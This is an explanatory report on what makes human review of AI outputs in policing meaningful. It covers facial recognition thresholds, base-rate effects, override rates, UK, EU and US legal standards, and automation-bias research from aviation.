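# Human Review of AI Decision Support in Policing: What Makes It a Real Check

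## How AI outputs reach police decisions

Human review of AI decision support means that a person checks what an AI system produces before a police force acts on it. AI decision support is any system whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes. The output may be a possible face match, an alert, a risk score or a draft document, and the reviewer must accept, reject or change it. The College of Policing, the professional body for policing in England and Wales, sets out this arrangement in its official guidance, *Deciding when to use AI* (2025), under which a human "makes the decision advised by AI".

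It is hard to tell how many police tools work this way. Muir and O'Connell (2025), in *Policing and Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Police Foundation think tank, found little public information about which tools British forces have or how they use them. Much of the activity is office work, such as blacking out personal details in documents. Better figures exist for face recognition. For 2024, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports 252,798 searches of stored photographs, plus 4.6 million faces scanned by live cameras in England and Wales. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* gives a later annual figure of 8.6 million live scans.

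### Four kinds of output

A candidate list is the set of possible matches that a search returns, usually in order of similarity. For example, a detective may have a still from a shop camera but not know who the person in it is. An operator runs the still against stored photographs, and the software returns the most similar faces. Police call this retrospective facial recognition. British forces mostly search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody images by Liberty Investigates' count. Fingerprint searches also produce candidate lists.

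Live alerts arrive while the person is still in view. Cameras in a street compare passers-by with a watchlist, and nearby officers get a notification when a face resembles one on it. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), from London's Metropolitan Police, includes a session in Croydon on 15 October 2026, when the cameras ran for about four hours with 18,527 people on the watchlist. About 26,000 faces passed the cameras and the system raised 17 alerts, all correct by the force's account. Officers made seven arrests and took no action on eight alerts. Number-plate readers check vehicles against a list in the same way, and other products are designed to detect gunfire from sound or weapons in video. Quality varies a great deal. JUSTICE's *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing* (2025) cites a gunshot detector with a claimed accuracy of 97%, which an independent review put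 at 14%.

Risk scores and forecasts predict future events. The best-known British example is HART, which Durham Constabulary deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided whether to charge someone or offer a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the score, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). Other tools, such as the American product PredPol, forecast where crime is likely so that police can direct patrols there. Forces that answered Muir and O'Connell's survey listed similar tools, for forecasting demand and identifying exploitation early, among those they had adopted or were considering.

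A forecast is harder for a reviewer to check than a face match, because someone can find out now whether two photographs show the same person, but nobody can check today whether a suspect will reoffend next year. Some of the public resistance to these tools is also about more than accuracy. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to rate 13 police uses of AI. All four groups that returned a rating for individual risk assessment called it unacceptable, and they objected more to the idea itself than to how it was carried out. The three groups that rated live face recognition all put it at medium risk.

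Generated text is the newest kind of AI output. Software now drafts witness statements from body-camera audio, and it also transcribes, translates and summarises. The reviewer is usually the officer whose name goes on the document. The errors can be strange. For example, JUSTICE mentions a draft that wrongly placed an officer at the scene.

### From a photograph to an arrest

Several people handle a face search before anyone is arrested, and at nearly every stage one of them could stop a mistake. The stages usually follow the order below, though the details differ between countries and forces.

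1. An investigator chooses the probe image, meaning the picture of the unknown person. It may come from CCTV, a phone or social media. The investigator or the operator can refuse to search with a picture that is too poor. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, describes a search on a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face, which led to 17 months behind bars for Christopher Gatlin, an innocent man.
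2. The algorithm runs. The Congressional Research Service, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), divides its work into three operations: detecting a face, converting its features into a mathematical template, and comparing that template with others to produce a similarity score. Nobody intervenes during this stage, although people decided beforehand which photographs to search.
3. The system returns a candidate list. The offender may not be in the database at all, and a system that simply returns the nearest faces will still put somebody at the top. An operator who keeps that possibility in mind can close the search with no result.
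4. An examiner compares the probe with the candidates and passes on one of them, or none. This is the check that police forces usually mean when they promise human review.
5. An investigator receives the name as a lead and looks for other evidence. If nothing else ties the person to the offence, the investigator can drop the lead.
6. In the United States the investigator will often ask a judge for an arrest warrant, and the judge can refuse. But the judge knows only what the application contains. In England and Wales officers can arrest on reasonable suspicion without a warrant, so this check may not occur.
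7. Officers make the arrest. They can still compare the person in front of them with the original image, and listen to what that person tells them.

How much protection these reviews provide depends on whether each person judges afresh. If an examiner, an investigator and a judge each independently caught half of all wrong names, one wrong name in eight would get past all three. If the investigator and the judge simply trusted the examiner, half would get past. Reviewers at the later stages are at risk of doing this because each person tends to receive the previous person's conclusion with less of the material behind it.

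The third stage gets harder as databases grow. Adensamer and Klausner (2021) point out in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* that matching software finds more close matches in larger fingerprint and DNA databases, so a search can turn up suspects even when the true offender is not in the database. The same applies to face recognition. If the software is set so that it wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people, a single search against 19 million photographs would produce about 19 wrong matches on average.

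With live alerts, the whole sequence takes only a few moments. The watchlist replaces the database, and there may be no separate examiner and no investigator. Officers near the camera look at the alert and the passer-by and decide what to do.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight classify these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system produces an output and something happens as a result. The terms are common in the debate over autonomous weapons, where "in the loop" generally conveys direct human involvement in a process, as *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains. The AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* gives definitions that also apply to policing. A human in the loop must approve each decision before anyone acts on it. A human on the loop monitors the system in real time and steps in when something looks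 wrong.

A human over the loop audits results across many cases, though usage of this term is less settled. AI Forum New Zealand has a broader category, "human-in-command", for people who shape how an organisation uses and evaluates a system over time. The King's Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* uses "after-the-loop" for review after an operation. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) describes a police version of over-the-loop review, advising forces to retest their tools periodically and to set limits that trigger human review and retraining when a tool breaches them.

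These roles catch different problems. An examiner in the loop who rejects a candidate spares one person a visit from the police. A supervisor on the loop might notice three bad alerts in an hour and switch the cameras off. An auditor can find that errors fall mostly on one ethnic group, which nobody would see from a single case, but by then the police have already stopped those people. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because the operator can still intervene before the output takes effect.

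These labels can mislead because, as the King's Centre for Military Ethics warns, many who use them never define which loop they mean. With the Croydon cameras, officers were in the loop for 17 alerts. They had no decision to approve for the other 26,000 or so faces, and if the system missed a wanted man among them, no alert prompted an officer to check him. A force can truthfully say that a human decides on every stop and still have no human check on whom the system overlooks.

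### Confidence scores and thresholds

Whether a face becomes an alert depends on its similarity score, which some products call a confidence score. The score measures how alike two templates are. A score of 0.9, or "90%", does not mean there is a 90% chance that the templates come from the same person, because that chance also depends on the image quality, the number of faces searched and whether the right person was among them.

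The threshold is the score above which the system declares a match. Raising it reduces false positives (matches between different people) and increases false negatives (missed matches between pictures of the same person). Lowering it does the reverse. No setting removes both kinds of error, so somebody has to choose which to tolerate. The Metropolitan Police ran its live cameras at a minimum of 0.64 for the first nine and a half months of 2026.

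A dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software, recounted by the Federation of American Scientists, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared members of Congress with a set of mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon objected that the testers had used the default threshold of 80%, which it considered suitable for finding celebrities on social media, while its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. The ACLU replied that the default was itself a danger. Both had a point, and it is unclear how many customers change the default.

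Error rates at a given threshold come from tests, which are mostly easier than police work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures commercial systems on large sets of photographs. When searching for a mugshot in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, the best system wrongly identified someone about once in 300 searches and missed a correct match about once in 2,000. Accuracy falls quickly as image quality drops. The Federation of American Scientists found that a leading mugshot system missed about one match in 30 when comparing kiosk photographs with visa photographs, up from one in 500 with mugshots. Kiosk photographs are still far better than most CCTV images.

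The same threshold also produces different error rates for different groups of people. NIST's tests of the top system in March 2025 produced false matches in about one in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Ratios between small groups are noisy, and the chief scientist of one face recognition company puts the racial gap in practice at a factor of about 1.5, but there is little doubt about the direction of the difference. A reviewer is therefore mistaken to treat a score of 0.7, for example, as equally strong evidence for every face.

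### Why a rarely wrong system can be wrong half the time

Even with a good threshold, most alerts can be wrong when few of the people scanned are on the watchlist. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces, including those of 10 people on the watchlist. If the system raises one false alert for every 10,000 faces and finds nine of the 10 people, officers receive about 10 false alerts and nine true ones, so about 53% of the alerts are wrong.

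Nothing has malfunctioned. The false alerts come from a huge crowd and the true ones from a tiny group, so a small error rate on the crowd can outweigh a high success rate on the group. Statisticians call the proportion of wanted people in the crowd the base rate, and the mistake of ignoring it the base-rate fallacy. If everything else stays the same and only the number of listed people changes, the reliability of an alert changes completely:

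| Listed people among 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 1% |

The situation in the top row has occurred in practice. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations, and the system produced one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology. The error rate was very low per face scanned but 100% per alert.

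In London's street deployments, by contrast, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, according to POST. The force's false alert rate was about one in 300,000 faces, roughly a thirtieth of the rate in the worked example, and it often sets up its cameras in crime hotspots, where many wanted people pass. South East Londoner, a local news site, reports from the force's records that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The claim that most face recognition alerts are wrong is therefore no longer true of London, but it could become true again with a new site, a shorter watchlist or a less accurate product.

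The Metropolitan Police calculates its published false alert rate by dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned, so the rate doesn't show how often an alert is wrong. At Barking on 27 January 2026, the system scanned 16,935 faces and raised ten alerts, one of them false. The recorded rate was 0.006%, but officers on the street deal only with alerts, and 10% of those were false that day.

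Officers cannot tell from a threshold or an average which alert is wrong. To find out, the reviewer has to bring in information that the system did not use and be prepared to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that face recognition is often more accurate than people are and that its mistakes fall on difficult cases, so a person who only looks at the same two pictures may be unable to correct them. The European Data Protection Supervisor considers a decision in effect automated, regardless of who signs it, if the reviewer accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

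## What makes a review meaningful

A review is meaningful when the reviewer is able and willing to reject wrong outputs and the reviewer's decision changes what happens. A rubber stamp is formal approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the output was right, so an officer's name on a decision does not show that the officer checked anything. The test is what the same officer would have done with a similar match if the system had picked the wrong person. The review is meaningful if the officer would probably have noticed the error and the police would then have left that person alone. If the approval would have gone through anyway, the review is a rubber stamp, even when the actual match is right.

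No reviewer catches every error, so a review can only be more or less meaningful. How good it has to be depends on what the police do with the result. A match that leads straight to an arrest needs a better check than one that leads an analyst to open a file.

### Sign-off, corroboration, appeal and audit

A person can sign off on a decision without reviewing it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. A hiring manager weighs up the score, profile and answers of the candidate who gets the job, but rejects another candidate with a click because an automated process gave them a low score. The manager approved both decisions but reviewed only the first. A police force could do the same with risk scores by studying the high ones closely and approving the low ones with a click.

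Corroboration is evidence, such as a fingerprint at the scene, that links a person to an offence and does not derive from the AI output. A reviewer may need corroboration, but having it is not the same as reviewing the output. An examiner can reject a bad match from the pictures alone, and a detective can have phone records that contradict a match without ever comparing them with it. The Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* (2020), a law governing how the state's public agencies use the technology, has separate rules for review and corroboration. One section requires human review of important decisions, and another prohibits police from using a match as "the sole basis to establish probable cause", the standard that US police must meet for an arrest.

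An appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, so even a successful one cannot undo a weekend spent in a cell. It also usually happens only if the affected person finds out and complains.

Audits examine past cases, often only a sample. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making under the UK's general data protection law, rules out occasional spot checks as a substitute for review because some decisions would go unchecked. The draft also does not count people who only design the system or enter its data as reviewers. They act before anyone knows what the system will decide about a particular person.

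### The conditions for a real check

Suppose a search links a shop-camera image to a man in the custody database. The reviewer needs five things to stop a mistake.

Someone reviewing a facial recognition match needs the original image, the custody photograph and facts the software did not use, such as that the man in the custody photograph was in hospital when the original image was taken. Without such facts, the reviewer may accept a match to a lookalike. All this information is of little use if the reviewer cannot interpret it.

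**Competence.** A reviewer must be able to tell similar-looking strangers apart, which is difficult, and must know what a similarity score means and when the software tends to fail. An unskilled reviewer may reject many matches but choose the wrong ones to reject. Even an expert examiner cannot recover detail that a blurred image doesn't contain.

Reviewers need enough time to check the computer's result. An examiner who must clear 200 matches in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, even without breaks. That may be enough to reject an obvious mismatch, but not for outside checks such as calling a hospital. More time doesn't guarantee a real check, though, because an officer can spend an hour on a file and still assume throughout that the computer is right.

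**Authority.** If the examiner spots the error but the investigation goes ahead regardless, the man is no better off than if nobody had looked. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems, says reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and that the reporting lines in their job descriptions should show this. Without the other conditions, a reviewer with authority can only guess when to use it.

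**A decision that takes effect before the harm.** Correctly rejecting an AI recommendation can prevent an arrest only if the rejection comes before the arrest. Early review is not enough by itself, because a reviewer can still approve the recommendation without examining it.

The conditions trade off to some extent. For example, a skilled examiner needs less time than a novice. But even a skilled examiner with plenty of time cannot provide a real check if they get the match after the arrest or have no power to reject it.

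All five together make a reviewer able to reject wrong outputs, but the definition also requires the reviewer to be willing to do so. In Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US*, Maria De-Arteaga, who studies human reviewers of AI decisions at the University of Texas at Austin, said of human oversight that "by itself it doesn't provide you any guarantees". She said training and time strongly affect how many of a machine's mistakes people catch.

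### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Police forces can easily calculate the override rate, which is the share of all of a system's outputs that reviewers reject or change. The rate is an incomplete measure of review because two reviewers with the same rate can provide very different protection.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 matches are wrong. One reviewer rejects 100 matches at random. Because a tenth of all matches are wrong, this reviewer throws out about 10 wrong matches and 90 right ones. A second reviewer examines the evidence and also rejects 100 matches, of which 70 are wrong and 30 are right. The table adds a third reviewer, who accepts every match.

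| | Rejects at random | Examines the evidence | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches rejected | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| Right matches rejected | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Catch rate (share of wrong matches rejected) | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| False rejection rate (share of right matches rejected) | 10% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Share of accepted matches that are wrong | 10% | 3.3% | 10% |
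| Correct decisions | 820 | 940 | 900 |

The random reviewer does not improve the quality of the matches. An officer who receives a match this reviewer accepted has the same one-in-ten chance of pursuing the wrong person as an officer who receives an unreviewed match. The number of wrong matches falls from 100 to 90, but only because the reviewer rejects a tenth of all matches, including 90 good leads. Of the 900 matches the second reviewer accepts, 30 are wrong.

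The general rule is simple. Call the original share of wrong matches *p*, the catch rate *c* and the false rejection rate *f*. The share of accepted matches that are wrong is then

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If *c* equals *f*, the expression reduces to *p*, and the review does not change the quality of the matches. Review improves quality only when the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong matches than of the right ones.

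Counting correct decisions can mislead too. The reviewer who accepts everything gets 900 decisions right, more than the random reviewer, but catches no errors. Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that overall accuracy is a poor guide when one kind of error matters more than another. In cancer detection, her example, missed cases may be the more serious errors, so it can make more sense to judge a test by its sensitivity, the share of actual cases it finds. A reviewer's catch rate is the same measure applied to wrong matches.

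A low override rate can be consistent with good review. If only 10 of 1,000 matches were wrong, a perfect reviewer would override just 1%. To interpret an override rate, a force needs some idea of how many outputs were wrong, which it can get, for example, by adding cases with known answers to the queue. The ICO's toolkit advises organisations to log each override with the reviewer's reasons. The reasons are more useful than the count, because a reviewer who rejects outputs at random will struggle to give good ones.

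### What the legal tests require

Lawmakers have mostly addressed human review indirectly, by restricting decisions that involve no human. Article 11 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A state can authorise exceptions by law, but must then give people at least a right to human intervention.

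The article does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU 2016/680)* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body of data protection regulators, partly answers this. Whoever intervenes must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and must review all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. But this passage concerns the intervention that someone can request after a machine has decided. It does not specify how thoroughly an officer must check a match beforehand.

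Section 49 of the UK's Data Protection Act, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* (2018), used to bar police from taking any significant decision by automated processing alone unless a law required or authorised it. Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* replaced that rule and came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

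The new wording makes it harder to argue that any human involvement is enough, but the Act does not define "meaningful" or mention skill, time or authority. A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on whether particular arrangements qualify.

Parliament also narrowed the prohibition to decisions that involve sensitive processing, such as using biometric data to identify someone, with exceptions for explicit consent and for decisions that a law requires or authorises. Police may automate other significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Police can skip these safeguards when necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation, for example, but someone must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable, which may be too late for the person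 affected.

The ICO's draft guidance is the fullest British attempt to say what "meaningful" requires. A reviewer should consider every decision before it takes effect, while the outcome can still change, and should have the influence, discretion and authority to change it. The same reviewer should understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and take the relevant data into account. The organisation should record how the reviewer was involved each time.

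Police cannot simply adopt this list as their legal standard, though, because the draft covers the general data protection regime and refers police to separate guidance on law enforcement, as the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains. That separate guidance, the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, still describes the old law. It calls for careful analysis of "all the available input and output data, rather than just a token review", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final general guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

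Organisations have a reason to overrate their own reviews, because the rules on automated decisions do not apply to systems with meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead. It also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and cover AI users in general, so they provide little evidence of how many errors reviewers catch, especially in police forces.

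The European Commission's *Article 14* (2026), the official text of the EU AI Act's provision on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on automated output), stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces. For remote biometric identification, two people must also verify a match, with an exception for law enforcement. Article 14 does not define effective oversight or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider can meet the general requirements with a clear display and an override button, even if nobody ever uses the button.

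These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package, moving the start date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the group covers only specified uses in law enforcement, so some police AI falls outside it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate provision for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

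Washington State defines "meaningful human review" as review or oversight by one or more trained people "who have the authority to alter the decision under review". The training must cover what the software can and cannot do, how to interpret and act on its output, and the review requirement itself. Agencies must also keep records that allow auditing. The definition specifies who may review more clearly than the European provisions do. It does not specify what reviewers must look at, how long they should take or when they must do the review, so a trained sergeant who approves every match without reading it could arguably satisfy it.

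The comparison below shows which of the five conditions each text expressly covers.

| Text | Relevant information | Competence | Time | Authority | Before effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Article 29 Working Party opinion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| UK Data Protection Act, sections 50A–50D | No | No | No | No | Partly |
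| ICO draft guidance (general) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ICO police guidance (under review) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Washington State law | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

None of the statutes here requires a minimum review time. The ICO's audit toolkit recommends a manageable caseload and enough staff for reviewers to give each task appropriate time, but this is only advice. A force could comply with the wording of every statute while giving its reviewers a few seconds per match, though a court could decide that such a review was not meaningful or effective.

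### The English rule against fettering discretion

An older principle in the English courts is relevant to rubber-stamping. Public authorities that are given a discretion by law must actually exercise it in each case, and they unlawfully fetter it if they bind themselves to a rigid policy in advance. They may have policies, but they must not "close their ears" to other considerations, a phrase Williams takes from the *British Oxygen* case.

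*Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) describes a case called *Lavender*, in which the housing minister had a policy of refusing to release land for mineral working if the agriculture minister opposed it. The court held the policy unlawful because it made the agriculture minister's objection the only consideration that mattered. A police force would probably face the same problem if it told officers to refuse a rehabilitation programme to everyone with a high risk score, whatever else they knew about the person.

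The principle is much weaker against habitual deference. Butler argues that, on the closely related question of whether a decision-maker has delegated a power, English courts focus on who makes the final decision and pay little attention to what shaped it. In *New College London*, the Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation to the colleges that issue confirmations to overseas students who need visas, because immigration officials "retain the last word" and had refused a significant number of applicants who held a confirmation. Butler thinks the same reasoning would leave little scope to challenge decision-support tools, even where the official lacks the time, expertise or information to question a recommendation.

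The two reviewers show the problem with using refusals as evidence of independent judgement, because the one who rejected at random also refused a significant number. A court deciding whether officials had really kept control would need to know whether they tended to refuse the right people.

Williams is more hopeful about the older doctrines. She expects public authorities to struggle to justify decisions in which a person follows an algorithm's suggestion without further consideration, and she sees the rules on fettering and delegation as useful tools against over-reliance. Butler's view is more convincing for ordinary police work, where a claimant would seldom have a written policy to cite and would have to prove what an officer was thinking. A duty to give reasons would make the officer's thinking easier to prove. In *Loomis*, an American sentencing case that Williams discusses, the Supreme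 Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a risk score but required them to explain the other factors that independently supported the sentence.

Even a good review of each case does not fulfil every duty a police force has. South Wales Police required two people, including at least one officer, to agree before anyone acted on a live face recognition alert. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that this "human failsafe" did not satisfy the force's duty to consider equality. The judges reasoned in paragraph 185 that the duty concerns the process a public body follows, and that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying others. The force had never found out for itself whether the software was biased. Its reviewers also had many false alerts to catch. Williams reports that these made up 208 of the 290 alerts in the deployments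 before the court.

### Hard cases

A review can be meaningful even when the officer agrees with the system. Suppose an officer compares the original images, finds that the man's known movements fit the offence, looks for evidence against him and accepts the match. Her review is meaningful because the same work would probably have exposed a wrong match. When a system is usually right, a good reviewer will usually agree with it. The ICO's draft likewise counts it as meaningful review when a manager checks the data before deciding to issue a warning to an employee whom a clocking-in system has flagged as repeatedly late.

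Frequent agreement, then, does not show that officers are merely applying whatever the system recommends. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records earlier advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. It seems sensible to read this as advice against officers agreeing without checking, however often their agreement turns out to be justified.

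Suppose an officer approves a match after two seconds and is right. We can't judge her review by that result, since the reviewer who accepts everything in the example above is right 900 times out of 1,000. Two seconds can be enough to catch an obvious error, such as an alert that pairs a teenage girl with a man of 60, which almost anyone would reject. But a look that short won't guard against a lookalike of the same age and sex, which is the sort of error that good face recognition software is more likely to make. Her supervisors can't tell from one quick approval whether she would catch either kind of error. They would have to see what she does with wrong matches, including difficult ones.

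The third officer may accept a match alone but lacks the authority to reject one without a supervisor's consent, so his review is not meaningful by itself. He and the supervisor together might still provide a real check if the supervisor considers his reasons properly and nobody acts on the match in the meantime. If the match stands until the supervisor replies, police can arrest someone while a correct objection is still unanswered.

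Requiring a supervisor's consent can also undo much of a skilled reviewer's work. Suppose the officer wants to reject the same 70 wrong matches and 30 right ones as the better reviewer above, and the supervisor agrees to half of each. Only 35 wrong matches and 15 right ones drop out. Of the 950 that remain, 65 are wrong, or 6.8%, about double the share when the officer could decide alone. A supervisor who examined the evidence and blocked only the mistaken rejections would improve the result, saving 30 good leads without letting any more wrong matches through. Both supervisors count equally under Washington's definition, as long as they have the training and the authority to alter the decision.

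## Automation bias and selective agreement

A reviewer can have the information, skill, time and authority to reject a wrong match and still accept it. Psychologists have described two reasons for this. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Selective agreement means following an AI output when it fits what one already believes and discounting it when it does not.

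An officer with automation bias accepts a facial recognition match because the computer produced it, while an officer who agrees selectively accepts it because they already suspected the man in the photograph. If the match is a surprise, the officer with automation bias will probably still accept it, but the selective officer may reject it even when it is right.

### Errors in the cockpit

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s computers did much of the flying on airliners, partly because human error had caused so many accidents. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, in research with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the new errors people made with these computers and divided them into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong output despite available signs that it is wrong. A police officer makes this error by arresting a man flagged by facial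 recognition who is visibly too old to be the offender. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an officer overlooks a wanted man because the camera raised no alert.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing the same task with and without a computer's help. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters explained that the gauges and the map were always right but that the computer sometimes made mistakes.

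Over 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA that appears to describe the same experiment, gives these averages per person:

| | With the computer | Instruments only |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the computer did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
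| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Almost a quarter of the students with the computer followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none, even though the correct readings were on the same screen. On average, the students underestimated the computer, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. Doubting the computer in general did not make most of them check each instruction, so officers who call themselves sceptical of face recognition may still follow a bad match.

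Across all 100 events, however, the students with the computer did better, because its correct prompts helped them more often than its mistakes misled them. Overall accuracy can hide the more serious errors, but a force cannot conclude from automation bias alone that its officers would do better without the tool.

Professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

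Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for any police force that relies on reviewers' written reasons. An officer may sincerely write that the suspect's build confirmed the match without ever having checked the build.

### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and a prompt lets people skip it. Skitka tested this in three further studies, asking 200 students what they would do if a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about an aircraft engine, a car or a nuclear reactor. This time the questions stated both readings and the reliability of each source. The students showed no overall preference for the computer. If people in the simulator had looked at the gauges and then dismissed them, the students should have preferred the computer too.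 Skitka concluded that the people in the simulator had probably not looked. However, the students' emergencies were hypothetical, and they had no other tasks to do while deciding.

The same studies also found a different preference, for whichever source indicated a need to act. Only one source did so in the car and reactor questions, and students tended to favour it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. The preference depended partly on the risks and disappeared when stopping the car meant stopping in a dangerous neighbourhood. It may still matter in policing, because a match suggests something to do and an unchecked alibi does not.

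The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of research on advanced AI, describes a larger experiment that also supports the effort explanation. The 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and people with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer mistakes. A police system would create the same imbalance if officers could accept a match with one click but had to write an explanation to reject it. The ICO's advice to log the reasons for every override has this drawback unless reviewers must also explain their acceptances.

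People also learn to trust a system that is usually right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Skitka's figures fit this, since students who thought the computer gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors. (Her text describes the relationship the other way round, but the correlations are negative.)

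A better product could therefore lower the catch rate of the officers who review its matches. The overall result need not be worse. If wrong matches fell from 100 to 20 in every 1,000 and the catch rate fell from 70% to 40%, 12 wrong matches would get past the reviewer instead of 30. But the review would have given each of those 12 people less protection.

Shared responsibility is another possible cause. People tend to put in less effort when they work in a group, and they may treat a computer as a group member. Students in the simulator who felt the computer had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

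Skitka also tested whether a second person would help, comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs did no better. Telling students that they must verify the computer's recommendations made no significant difference either. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

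The result for pairs is a reason for caution about rules like the two-person check in South Wales, though the comparison is imperfect. In Skitka's pairs, one student flew while the other did arithmetic and helped to watch the screen. That is more like two busy officers beside a camera van than two examiners in separate rooms. A second reviewer who judges the match without knowing the first reviewer's answer might well do better.

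Some people may regard the computer as an authority, or doubt themselves. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume he has missed something rather than that the computer is wrong. An officer who sees little resemblance between two faces could reason the same way about software advertised as 99% accurate.

### Are trained people less deferential?

Most of Skitka's participants were students doing an unfamiliar task. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, some of it wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

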